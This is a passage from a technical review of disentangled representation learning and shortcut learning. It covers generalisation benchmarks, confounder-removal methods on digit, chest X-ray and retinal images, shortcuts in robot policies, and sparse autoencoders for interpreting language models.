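| Shapes3D | CNN | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 48.9 |
| CelebGlow | SlowVAE | 70.3 | 53.9 | 69.5 | 43.7 |
| CelebGlow | CNN | 95.4 | 75.9 | 86.9 | 57.9 |
| MPI3D, real images | SlowVAE | 89.0 | −16.6 | −10.9 | −31.5 |
| MPI3D, real images | CNN | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |

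On the real images, SlowVAE predicted the factors well under the random split but failed under all three systematic splits. The CNN also did badly on the systematic splits, but not as badly as SlowVAE. SlowVAE was about 11 points behind the CNN even on the random split, so some of the gap on the systematic splits comes from information that its ten coordinates did not capture.

SlowVAE scored 66.7 for extrapolation on dSprites, the best of all 17 approaches. It lost this lead when Schott and colleagues limited the rotations to a quarter turn so that no two labels described the same picture, scoring 77.1 to the CNN's 78.4. In the composition split of this modified dataset, a small change to the architecture helped far more than disentanglement. SlowVAE reached 58.9 and the CNN 53.3, while a convolutional network that also received the coordinates of each pixel reached 99.1.

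Models handled new combinations of factors easily on Shapes3D. Schott and colleagues suggest that this is because the floor, wall and object are always in about the same place, so a network can get each colour from a fixed part of the image. On MPI3D, the network has to find the robot arm first. Photographic detail is probably not the main difficulty, since most models had similar scores on simulated images of the same scenes.

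Networks pretrained on ImageNet had the best scores on the real MPI3D images, with 49.0 for composition, 72.2 for interpolation and 54.1 for extrapolation. Current vision models learn from far more images than these networks did, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. The comparison between SlowVAE and the CNN remains more relevant because both learned from the same restricted images, although only the CNN had labels while learning its features.

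### How the predictions go wrong

To locate the errors, Schott and colleagues also tested images in which only one factor had an unseen value. The models predicted the other factors about as accurately as under the random split, though with more variation. Most of the error was in the factor with the unseen value.

For that factor, the models tended to predict something closer to the average. The study measured this with the ratio

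r = |prediction − mean| / |true value − mean|.

If the mean position is 0.5, the true one 0.9 and the prediction 0.6, then the ratio r is (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25. Most ratios were between 0 and 1. The models also made similar mistakes. On every image set except CelebGlow, the extrapolated predictions of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.57, and every model's predictions correlated negatively with the true values.

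A calculation from the design of the MPI3D extrapolation split shows how much of the loss this can explain. The training images lack the last of six colours, the last of three camera heights, the last of three background colours and the last four positions on each axis. Suppose a model replaces each unseen value with the nearest training value and makes no other errors. If all seven factors count equally, it scores about 78. If it instead predicts the training mean for every unseen value, it scores about 31.

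The CNN's 18.3 is not far below the second figure, so predictions shifting towards the mean could account for most of its drop in score. SlowVAE's −31.5 is much lower, which implies that it also made large errors on factors whose values it had seen in training. Camera height is a likely cause. Schott and colleagues found that it had a large effect, because a new height moves everything else in the picture, including the tip of the arm.

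### What a perfect representation would change

Among the four disentanglement methods, models with higher DCI disentanglement tended to predict the factors better, with a correlation of 0.63. This doesn't show that separating the factors on the training images improves performance on new ones, because Schott and colleagues computed DCI on both training and test images. An encoder that fails on new images will have both a low DCI score and poor predictions. The correlation also varied between image sets and splits, and the disentanglement methods did worse overall than the networks trained with labels.

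The study then replaced the encoder with an oracle that gave the readout the true factors, in some runs with their signs flipped. The readout was trained only on the training examples, and it predicted the true factors with an R² of at least 0.99 on every split of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D.

This result shows that a small readout can extrapolate if the representation stays correct on new images, so the readout is not what limits these models. But the oracle's coordinates are correct outside the training range by construction, which the trained encoders failed to achieve. The failures therefore come from the encoder, and the experiment does not show that any encoder can avoid them.

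The oracle also had the easiest possible format. SlowVAE's theorem allows only reordering and sign flips, but Ada-GVAE and PCL may also stretch each factor, a case that Schott and colleagues did not test. Suppose a coordinate equals z³ and the training images cover z from 0 to 0.5. The readout has to learn a cube root, but networks made of piecewise linear units tend to continue in a straight line beyond their training data. A line that continues the cube root's slope from z = 0.5 gives 1.67 at z = 1, where the correct value is 1. So even an encoder that is right everywhere, up to stretching, may not be enough for the readout to generalise to unseen values.

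### Encoders trained on more than the readout

Only the readout needs labels, so it may be tested on conditions that were in the encoder's training data but not in its own. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble et al., 2020) distinguishes this case from the one where the conditions are new to both.

Dittadi and colleagues used images of a robot finger with three joints next to a cube. The images vary in seven factors, which are the three joint angles and the cube's rotation, colour and position in two directions. The dataset has a million simulated images and 1,809 annotated photographs of the real apparatus. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs, some on single images and others on pairs that differed in one factor. Only the models trained on pairs reached high disentanglement, and 29% of them had a DCI score above 99%.

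All the encoders learned from simulated cubes in eight colours. In one test, the readout learned from red cubes only and then predicted the other factors for cubes of the remaining seven colours. Higher disentanglement went with lower error, both in this test and when the eight colours were divided in other ways. The relation was strong for decision-tree readouts and mild for small neural networks.

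To see how separation helps, suppose an encoder mixes the cube's position p with its colour c in the coordinates h₁ = p + c and h₂ = p − c. If red is c = 0, both coordinates equal the position in all the labelled images. A decision tree may then use h₁ alone, which makes it wrong by 0.5 for a cube with c = 0.5. If position and colour had separate coordinates, the tree would not use the colour coordinate, because it never varied during training. A neural network that gives h₁ and h₂ equal weight also gets the right answer, because the colour cancels out. This fits the weaker relation for neural networks, which Dittadi and colleagues attribute to the networks' ability to undo mixing.

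The relation weakened when the cubes had four colours that were also new to the encoder, and it was minor at best on the real photographs. Adding noise to the training images helped more. It clearly improved predictions on images that were new to the encoder, but made no difference on familiar ones. With noise, the error in the cube's position on real photographs was below 5% of its range in each direction. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), which introduced MPI3D, had also found that learned models transferred poorly from simulated to real images, although settings chosen in simulation remained useful.

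In the cow example, this is a reason to train the encoder on unlabelled images that include beaches, even if all the labelled cows stand on grass. Disentanglement can then help the readout handle a background that was in the encoder's training data but not in its own. The robot experiment is an easier problem, though, because the cube's colour was not a cue for the quantities the readout had to predict.

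### New combinations in the same pixels

Composition would seem to be where disentanglement should help most, since every individual value is familiar. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this with ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs, which had to reconstruct images from dSprites and Shapes3D. The training images had gaps of three sizes:

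- a single combination of all the factors, such as small ellipses in one corner at certain angles, which was one of 243 cells on dSprites;
- every image with a certain pair of values, such as squares on the right-hand side, although squares occurred on the left and other shapes on the right;
- a whole range of one factor, such as everything on the right-hand side.

Every model could fill only the smallest of the three gaps, however disentangled it was. Given a square on the right to reconstruct, entangled models tended to produce a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones produced a familiar shape. A decoder given the true factors had a lower error than the full models but still drew the wrong shape.

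Montero and colleagues also tested a task that requires recombination. The model receives two images and the name of one factor, and must redraw the first image with that factor taken from the second. For the smallest gap in the training data, the error was 36.6 on training images and 13.7 on the missing ones. For the missing pair of values, it rose from 50.1 to 346.1, and for the missing range, from 31.7 to about 19,100. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) describes earlier reports of success with VAEs as not robust.

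A readout does not use the decoder, so poor reconstructions would matter less for shortcuts if the encoder still worked. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, therefore examined where encoders placed the unseen combinations in the same recombination task, which gave DCI scores above 0.95 in typical cases. The encoders shifted the codes for squares on the right towards those of familiar combinations. Encoders trained with labels to output the true factors made similar errors, so the failure is not specific to generative models.

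However, the models often succeeded when the two factors affected separate parts of the image. The table gives the reconstruction errors of one type of model, a Wasserstein autoencoder, which is a VAE variant with a looser constraint on individual codes. Its DCI score was about 0.95 or higher in every row.

| Image set | Missing combination | Pixels affected | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
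| dSprites | Squares on the right | Shared | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| Shapes3D | Blue or purple pills | Shared | 7.5 | 224.2 |
| Shapes3D | Certain floor colours with certain wall colours | Separate | 5.9 | 32.9 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders in half of the arm's vertical range | Shared | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders or spheres with a salmon background | Separate | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The floor-and-wall result is the weakest success, but another version of the same autoencoder did much better, with errors of 5.1 in training and 6.4 in testing. Montero and colleagues argue that a network can learn one mapping for each region when the factors affect separate regions of the image, but when shape and position determine the same pixels, it has to learn how the two combine.

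Models can generalise to unseen combinations of factors even when those factors affect the same pixels. A model trained on circles everywhere except the middle of the picture could reconstruct circles there, although horizontal and vertical position affect the same pixels. It failed when the gap was in a corner, where familiar examples did not surround it. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020), encoders also gave sensible codes to unseen combinations of object size and viewing angle on Shapes3D. So the position of the gap and the way the factors combine both seem to affect generalisation.

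Cows and backgrounds are closer to the favourable case, since an animal and the ground mostly occupy different pixels. If the training images include camels on sand and cows on grass, a cow on sand is a new combination of familiar parts. If they include no sand, then sand is an unseen value, and the results of Schott and colleagues give little reason to expect the encoder to represent it correctly.

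### Decoders that mix the factors again

A decoder can fail even with perfect inputs, which suggests that the factors become mixed after the representation. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) studied this with a very simple task. A network receives two coordinates, x and y, as separate inputs and has to draw a blurred spot at that location. The training images include every value of x and of y, but none has a spot inside a certain square region, which is either in the middle or in a corner.

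When the requested location was in the missing region, the networks usually drew several spots. They had combined memorised images, some with the right x and others with the right y. To follow the mixing through the network, Liang and colleagues measured how each layer's values respond to small changes in x and y. If J is the matrix of these responses and g = JᵀJ, their score is

1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|).

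Here g_xy is the dot product of the effects of x and y, which is zero under the assumption of orthogonal effects. The score fell from layer to layer, so the inputs were disentangled but the later layers were not.

Liang and colleagues found two remedies that both make the network represent each coordinate in the same space as the picture. One changes the architecture so that every value of x and every value of y gets its own picture-sized grid of numbers, and adds a penalty that pushes each grid towards a few simple, smooth patterns. The grids developed stripes, vertical for one coordinate and horizontal for the other, and the network could then draw spots in the missing region. Without the penalty, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar locations but the highest on new ones.

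The other remedy adds pictures of a single stripe to the training data, each showing one coordinate without the other. For a picture N pixels wide, there are 2N such stripes. Networks trained only on spots needed roughly N³ growth in the number of examples to reach 90% accuracy. With stripes, the number grew only in proportion to N, including about 7N spots from outside the missing region.

These results show that a disentangled layer is not enough for generalisation, and that the rest of the network can learn to preserve the separation. They are less directly useful against shortcuts, because the task has two factors and no encoder, whereas a classifier depends on its encoder. It is also unclear what would correspond to a stripe in a photograph, since no picture shows an animal's position without showing the animal. Liang and colleagues do not claim that the approach works universally, and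 leave standard disentanglement datasets and natural images to future work.

### Decoders with additive structure

For some generators, unseen combinations follow from familiar ones by simple arithmetic. Suppose the image is a sum of two parts that each depend on one factor:

g(z₁, z₂) = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂).

Then for any values a and a′ of the first factor, and b and b′ of the second,

g(a, b) = g(a, b′) + g(a′, b) − g(a′, b′).

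An additive decoder renders each group of factors separately and sums the results, so its picture of a cow on sand equals the cow on grass plus the camel on sand minus the camel on grass. Three familiar combinations therefore determine the fourth exactly. Lachapelle and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under further conditions, an autoencoder with such a decoder recovers the groups of factors behind each part and can render combinations that were missing from its training data. The guarantee covers new combinations of familiar values, but not values outside the training range.

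Additivity fails for the blurred spot because its brightness is the product of a vertical stripe and a horizontal one, not their sum. A network that Liang and colleagues trained on stripes alone therefore drew a plus sign at new locations, and it needed some examples of spots to learn to draw only the intersection. The theorem avoids this problem by allowing several factors in one part, so a spot's x and y can belong together. But it then doesn't guarantee that x and y are separated from each other, or guarantee generalisation to new combinations of the two.

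An additive decoder also does not determine how the encoder behaves on new images, a problem that *Lost in Latent Space* identified. Wiedemer and colleagues addressed it in 2024 for models that represent a scene as a set of objects. During training, the model recombines the codes of objects from different images, decodes them into a new image, and encodes that image. A penalty pushes the resulting codes to match the recombined ones. This trains the encoder on combinations missing from the dataset, and they proved that it handles these combinations correctly if the decoder is additive and the penalty reaches zero.

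Additivity fails in photographs wherever one thing hides another. Near a cow's outline, the cow's exact shape determines whether a pixel shows the ground. Cows and camels have different outlines, so the sum above would leave errors around the edges of the cow on sand.

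## Separating the shortcut from the intended factor when the two are correlated

The combinations of factors that would expose a shortcut are often present in the training data but rare. Suppose a network must distinguish low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), and in 95% of the training images low digits have thin strokes and high digits have thick ones. A rule based only on thickness is right for 95% of these images. Its accuracy falls to 50% on a balanced set, where all four combinations of digit group and thickness are equally common, and to 5% when the correlation is inverted, so that most low digits are thick and most high digits are thin.

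As in the earlier cow example, a predictor can still use the wrong factor after an encoder has separated the two. Suppose one latent coordinate follows thickness perfectly, and another gives the right digit group 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to thickness. Thickness matches the label in 95% of training images, so it is the better guide when the two coordinates disagree. The most accurate readout on the training distribution therefore ignores the digit coordinate, and scores 5% on inverted data. The exceptions to the thickness rule make the digit rule more accurate only if the network can recognise the digit group more than 95% of the time.

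### Why assuming independence makes separation harder

Most VAE methods for disentanglement assume independent factors, and correlation turns this assumption against them. Take the white square again, and let its position z₁ and size z₂ be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, so that squares on the right tend to be large. Their rescaled sum and difference,

(z₁ + z₂)/1.95 and (z₁ − z₂)/0.45,

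are independent standard normal variables, exactly as the VAE's prior requires. Position and size are not. A model that used them as its coordinates would generate many large squares on the left, which the data rarely contain, and its average log-probability per image would be 0.83 nats lower.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* proves a general version of this. If the true factors are dependent but the prior makes the latent coordinates independent, a model can match the distribution of images only with entangled coordinates. The disentangled solution therefore fits worse than an entangled one can, although it fits just as well when the factors are independent.

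The study then trained six VAE methods on image sets in which one pair of factors was correlated. Its entanglement score measures how hard it is to separate two factors using the latent coordinates. For object size and viewing angle in Shapes3D, the average score rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 with the strongest correlation, while the typical score for other pairs stayed at about 0.09. One coordinate usually tracked the joint change in size and angle, and another tracked small deviations from that pattern, much like the sum and difference above. The score rose less on dSprites (0.11 to 0.17) and MPI3D (0.16 to 0.20).

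A linear regression using 100 labelled images partly undid the mixing, lowering the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often gave perfect DCI disentanglement, even though the factors were still correlated across the pairs.

*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) replaces independence with the weaker assumption that all combinations of factor values are possible. Its penalty measures the distance between the set of codes that occur and the set of all combinations of their coordinate values. If digit group and thickness are each coded as −1 or 1, all four combinations occur, however rare two of them are, so the penalty is zero. If the codes are instead their sum and difference, each takes the values −2, 0 and 2, but they are never both 2, so the penalty is positive. The assumption, which the theorem on orthogonal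 effects also makes, fails if the correlation has no exceptions.

### Giving each factor its own part of the code

Someone who already knows the shortcut, and has labels for it, can tell the network where to put each factor. In *subspace splitting*, the encoder's output has two parts, z₁ and z₂. One linear classifier predicts the task label y₁ from z₁, and another predicts the shortcut label y₂ from z₂. In medical statistics, a variable like y₂ is a *confounder*. Training minimises

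average classification loss + λ·D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures the dependence between the parts and λ sets its weight. Without D, nothing would stop z₁ from containing thickness as well as the digit group, since thickness helps to predict the label.

One choice for D is *distance correlation*. For a batch of images, the calculation is as follows:

1. Compute the distance between the z₁ codes of every two images, and do the same for the z₂ codes.
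2. Centre each table of distances, so that all its rows and columns average zero.
3. Multiply the two tables entry by entry, average the products and take the square root.
4. Divide by a factor that makes the result 1 when the two parts are identical.

The result is high when images that are far apart in z₁ also tend to be far apart in z₂. When computed on the full distribution rather than a sample, it is zero only if z₁ and z₂ are independent, so it also detects dependence that ordinary correlation misses.

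Another choice is mutual information, which the method MINE estimates with a second network T. This network gives a score to each pair (z₁, z₂), and training maximises

average of T over real pairs − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

The shuffled pairs combine z₁ from one image with z₂ from another. The maximum over T is a lower bound on the mutual information between z₁ and z₂, and the encoder learns to reduce this bound. Since the codes keep changing, T needs many updates for each encoder update.

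*Adversarial training* uses a single code z, with no separate part for the confounder. One classifier is trained to predict the task label from z, and another is trained to predict the confounder from z. The encoder is trained to make the first classifier more accurate and the second less accurate. This can be done by reversing the sign of the second classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

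All three penalties work against the correct solution when the labels are correlated. Suppose z₁ holds the digit group perfectly and z₂ holds the thickness perfectly. In the training data, their distance correlation is 0.9 and their mutual information is 0.49 nats, so minimizing either pushes the model away from this solution. Adversarial training does the same, because the adversary can predict thickness with 95% accuracy from the digit group alone.

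*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) works this out for a linear problem with two factors with a correlation of 0.8. The network receives a noisy measurement of each factor, x₁ and x₂. The table gives the estimate of the first factor and the variance explained across both factors under three objectives.

| Objective | Estimate of factor 1 | Correlation 0.8 (training) | Correlation 0 (test) |
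|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| With independent codes | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| With conditionally independent codes | x₁ | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Ordinary regression uses x₂ to offset the noise in x₁, but this stops helping when the correlation disappears. Forcing the codes to be independent performs worse even on the training data. The third objective requires independence only among examples with the same value of a factor. For the digits, this means z₁ should contain no information about thickness among the high digits or among the low digits. A perfect code meets this condition no matter how strong the correlation is.

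A simpler remedy is *rebalancing*, which repeats images with rare label combinations until the labels are no longer correlated. If the labels agree in 95% of images, each exception has to appear 19 times as often relative to the other images. The correct codes are then independent in the training data, so the penalty no longer conflicts with the task.

### A benchmark on medical images

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared these methods on three tasks:

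- telling low digits from high ones, with stroke thickness as the confounder;
- detecting pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder;
- detecting drusen (deposits under the retina) on retinal scans, with an artificial image filter as the confounder.

The training images were selected so that task and confounder agreed in 95% of cases. The encoder produced four numbers, two for the task and two for the confounder. Training used five-fold cross-validation, with a different fifth of the data held out each time, and all images of a patient stayed in the same fold. Each model was then tested on the original test set, a balanced one, and one with the correlation inverted.

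The table shows AUROC for the main task on inverted data, where 50 is chance. It also shows how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the confounder from z₁ on balanced data, where 50% means that the classifier can't recover the confounder at all. Adversarial training has a single code, z, so the classifier uses z instead of z₁.

| Method | Digits: AUROC | X-rays: AUROC | Retina: AUROC | Digits: confounder read | X-rays: confounder read | Retina: confounder read |
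|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88 | 46 | 74 | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 90 | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 93 | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 96 | 72 | 92 | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 92 | 49 | 88 | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 98 | 85 | 98 | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| Mutual information | 98 | 85 | 97 | 48% | 52% | 53% |
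| Mutual information + rebalancing | 97 | 84 | 97 | 52% | 50% | 54% |

A rule that used only the confounder would have an AUROC of 5 on inverted data. Even networks with ordinary training scored much higher, so they used the intended factor as well as the confounder. The shortcut reduced performance most on X-rays, where the AUROC fell from 79 on balanced data to 46 on inverted data.

On the X-rays, distance correlation alone hardly improved on ordinary training, but with rebalancing it reached 85. The conflict between the penalty and the correlated labels would explain this. But the same conflict applies to mutual information, which reached 85 without rebalancing, and the benchmark does not explain the difference. Müller and Berens chose the settings separately for each method, which may have contributed to it.

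Rebalancing alone reached an AUROC of 84 on the X-rays, one point below the best methods and well within the variation between folds. Separation helped more on the retinal scans, where it raised the AUROC from 90 to 98 and made it vary much less between folds. On the digits, thickness was still almost fully readable in z₁ after rebalancing, at 84%, but the AUROC on inverted data was 97, so the classifier made little use of the shortcut even though it was in its input. A network can therefore rely on the intended factor without a clean separation, provided the training data make it clear enough which factor predicts the label.

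Müller and Berens also tested *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which did poorly. On the X-rays, its AUROC was 49 alone and 77 with rebalancing. They suggest that this is because MMD is sensitive to how the codes are distributed. Another possible cause is that the formula they give compares the distribution of z₁ codes with that of z₂ codes. The result is close to zero when one part is a copy of the other, so the formula does not measure dependence. The results on the retinal scans fit this explanation. With MMD and rebalancing, the nearest-neighbour classifier could read the filter from z₁ with 96% accuracy and the disease from z₂ with 80%.

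These methods help more when the correlation is stronger. On the digits, they brought no substantial gain on data with the correlation inverted until the shortcut and the intended factor agreed in more than about 85% of training examples. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points over ordinary training on the digits and 40 to 50 on the retinal scans. Training on the digits took 501 minutes with mutual information alone, but only three with distance correlation and rebalancing.

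All the methods in the table except ordinary training need a confounder label for every training image, so a person has to know which shortcut to look for. Removing one shortcut may also lead a network to use another. Müller and Berens cite a widely used set of COVID-19 chest X-rays in which almost all positive images came from one source and the negative ones from other hospitals. Networks trained on it relied on several cues to the source, including text markers and image borders, so labels for one cue would not have covered the rest.

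### Guessing which coordinate is the shortcut

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, propose a method called SITAR that uses no shortcut labels in training. It assumes that in a disentangled representation, the coordinates that encode a shortcut correlate more strongly with the task label than those that encode the intended factor. Training proceeds in four steps:

1. A β-VAE encodes each image as latent coordinates zⱼ.
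2. For each coordinate, the method computes vⱼ, the absolute correlation with the label across the batch.
3. It adds random noise to each coordinate, with a standard deviation of α·vⱼ.
4. The classifier learns to predict the label from the noisy code, and to give the same output for the noisy and the clean code.

The noise increases the classifier's training loss when it depends on coordinates with a large vⱼ. For small α, adding the noise is equivalent to penalizing the classifier's slope and curvature along each coordinate, with a weight proportional to vⱼ². The information stays in the code, but the classifier becomes less sensitive to it.

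Pal and colleagues first tested SITAR on digits coloured red or green. The task was again to tell low digits from high ones, but a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a model that sorted every digit correctly would score 75%. The table shows accuracy when the link between colour and label is reversed at test time.

| Colour matches label in training | Ordinary training | SITAR |
|---|---|---|
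| 50% | 73.8 | 69.9 |
| 70% | 66.7 | 70.2 |
| 90% | 27.3 | 71.5 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 70.3 |

The result in the last row is the most impressive because the training images contain no exceptions. Two rival methods, which give extra weight to images that a biased model gets wrong, also scored zero there. SITAR lost about four points when colour was uninformative and there was no shortcut to suppress.

The gain in this experiment depended on disentanglement. With a small β, the colour information was spread over many coordinates, and accuracy on reversed colours fell to about 10%. Adding equal noise to every coordinate didn't help either, so the gain came from directing the noise at particular coordinates.

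SITAR's results on photographs were weaker. Pal and colleagues removed all exceptions from the training data, so that every blond person was a woman and everyone else was a man. SITAR's accuracy at recognising blond hair was 58.9% for the worst combination of hair colour and gender, compared with 27.5% for ordinary training. When the training data showed waterbirds and landbirds only on matching backgrounds, the figures were 31.0% and 23.9%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

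With a pretrained network and training data that included exceptions, SITAR reached 87.3% on the birds, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 86.7% for the best competing method. But for these tests Pal and colleagues selected models by their accuracy on the worst group in a validation set, which requires shortcut labels. They also tested tumour detection on images from hospitals not in the training data, where staining and scanners differ, a problem similar to batch effects in cell microscopy. SITAR reached 83.3% accuracy and ordinary training 81.6%, a gap smaller than SITAR's variation between runs.

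### When the rule suppresses the intended factor

SITAR adds the most noise to whatever predicts the label best, which can be the intended factor. In the example with stroke thickness, the digit group defines the label. If one coordinate encoded the digit group perfectly, that coordinate would have a correlation of 1 with the label, compared with 0.9 for thickness. SITAR would then penalise reliance on the digit group more than reliance on thickness.

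The coloured digits avoid this in two ways. First, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so the digit group has a correlation of only 0.5 with the label, while colour has a correlation of 0.8 when it matches the label 90% of the time. Second, the β-VAE spreads digit shape over several coordinates, each with a low correlation, but encodes colour in a single coordinate. SITAR therefore benefits from an encoder that isolates the shortcut and leaves the intended factor spread over several coordinates. An encoder that gave the intended factor a single coordinate, which is the usual aim of disentanglement, could make the rule fail.

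Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that no method can avoid this kind of error using only images and labels. They describe two ways of producing the same coloured digits, each with data from two environments:

- Shape is the intended factor and matches the label 75% of the time in both environments. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
- Colour is the intended factor and matches the label 85% of the time in both environments. Shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

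Once the two environments are pooled, each combination of shape, colour and label is as common in one case as in the other. As in the impossibility theorem for disentanglement, a method that receives only the pooled data must get at least one of the cases wrong.

Lin and colleagues confirmed this with EIIL, which infers the environments from the errors of an ordinary model. When the unstable factor matched the label only 10% of the time at test, EIIL scored 67.2% with shape as the intended factor and 17.8% with colour. A method given the true environments scored 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively. The proof also applies to SITAR, which is newer than this experiment. Whichever factor is intended, colour has a correlation of 0.7 with the label and digit group 0.5, so the rule would direct more noise at colour in both cases.

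### When a robot follows the camera angle

Shortcuts of this kind also affect *vision-language-action models*, which control a robot using camera images and a written instruction. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how researchers assemble the training data. Large robot datasets combine many smaller ones, each recorded in one place with its own cameras and tasks. The camera view therefore indicates which dataset a scene comes from, and so which task is likely.

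In one experiment by Xing and colleagues, a real robot arm learned one instruction from one viewpoint and a second instruction from another. When the viewpoints were swapped, the arm succeeded in 20% of trials and scored 0.6 out of 1 for carrying out the task associated with the viewpoint instead of the one instructed. The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success rose to 75%, and the wrong-task score fell to zero. Adding viewpoints does not always help. In a simulation where each task had its own viewpoint, going from 2 viewpoints to 10 lowered success on new pairings of task and viewpoint to zero.

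*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by splitting the representation into a task code and a domain code. Its method, DILL, first trains two encoders on short clips from other robot datasets. The task encoder learns to give the same code to a clip before and after a change of viewpoint, background, lighting or image quality. The domain encoder learns to give the same code to different clips that have undergone the same change. A penalty pushes the combined codes towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which discourages correlation between the task and domain codes.

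The robot's model then learns from demonstrations to choose actions and to predict the task code of the next few frames. During training, a penalty keeps its representation of the current image uncorrelated with the domain code. After training, the model takes only the current image and the instruction as input.

Kim and colleagues tested DILL in simulation on ten tasks, five of which the model had seen only from the left and five only from the right. At test time they swapped the sides, so the model had seen every task and every view before, but not in these pairings. The table shows success with the original and the swapped views, and how often the robot carried out a task associated with the view instead of the one it was told to do.

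| Model | Original views: success | Swapped views: success | Swapped views: wrong task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| Same, with DILL's altered clips as extra data | 82% | 2% | 69% |
| Predicts future codes that mix task and domain | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL without future prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| DILL | 66% | 58% | 5% |

The model in the second row is an important control because it trained on the same altered clips, but its objective did not specify which differences between them were irrelevant. Predicting the future did not help either when the predicted code still contained the viewpoint. The improvement came from the separated codes, while future prediction mainly restored some of the success on familiar pairings.

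The results on a real robot were similar. When Kim and colleagues swapped the viewpoints associated with red and blue targets, the success rate was 29.7% with ordinary imitation and 80.2% with DILL. With DILL, the robot no longer chose the target associated with the view. A version that used the present task code instead of the future one reached 83.3%.

DILL needs no viewpoint labels for the robot's own demonstrations, but it does not discover the shortcut on its own. Its designers decided in advance that viewpoint, background, lighting and image quality should not affect the robot's actions, and built the training pairs accordingly. This did not protect DILL against other changes. On a separate robustness test, it succeeded in 68.4% of trials with altered camera views, compared with 10.4% for the best rival. When the instructions were altered, DILL succeeded in 2.9% of trials, compared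 with 70.5% for the same rival.

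## Temporal priors in the interpretation of language models

The methods described so far shape a representation while a network is learning it. Researchers also want to separate the factors inside trained networks, for example to find out whether a language model relies on a shortcut. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers called an *activation*. The methods in this section use these activations as data and aim to split each one into *features*, such as "this text is about biology" or "this word is a plural noun", without changing the model.

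Most methods assume that an activation x is a weighted sum of feature directions,

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m,

where most of the weights aⱼ are zero for any given token. This generator is linear, so it is simpler than a camera, but there may be far more features than dimensions. In the small language model Pythia-160M, an activation has 768 numbers, and researchers commonly look for 16,000 features or more. No linear readout can recover that many separate weights from 768 numbers, so recovery has to rely on most of them being zero.

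### Sparse autoencoders and the order of words

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) estimates the weights and the directions together:

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec.

Training learns the matrices W and the vectors b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is an estimated feature direction, and zⱼ is the estimated strength of feature j. The standard loss for one token is

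‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σⱼ|zⱼ|.

The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second favours codes with few active features. A common variant, the BatchTopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the largest values in each batch, an average of k per token.

The total loss is a sum over tokens, so shuffling all the tokens in the training text would not change it. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimising this loss therefore amounts to finding the most probable codes under a prior that assumes the codes of different tokens are independent and the number of active features follows the same distribution at every position. Real activations fit neither assumption. The activations of the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance in the current one, and the number of dimensions needed to describe an activation grew steadily with its position in the text.

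An SAE can still learn features that persist, because the language model has already mixed earlier tokens into each activation. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this persistence in ordinary SAEs. After a feature became active, later activations stayed aligned with its direction for hundreds of tokens in natural documents, but for far fewer in text assembled from unrelated sentences. Knowing which features were active one token earlier reduced the SAE's remaining reconstruction error by at most 0.9%. Ignoring time therefore makes reconstruction only slightly worse, so the case for a temporal prior depends on whether it finds better features.

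### Temporal Sparse Autoencoders

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the complaint that SAEs mostly find shallow features, such as "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". They argue that the meaning of a text changes slowly from token to token while its grammar changes quickly. Their method, the T-SAE, reserves 20% of its features for high-level information and leaves the other 80% for low-level information. Training has three parts:

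1. The high-level features alone must reconstruct the activation as well as they can.
2. All the features together must reconstruct it, so the low-level features learn what the high-level ones leave out.
3. A contrastive term makes the high-level features similar for neighbouring tokens and different for tokens from other texts.

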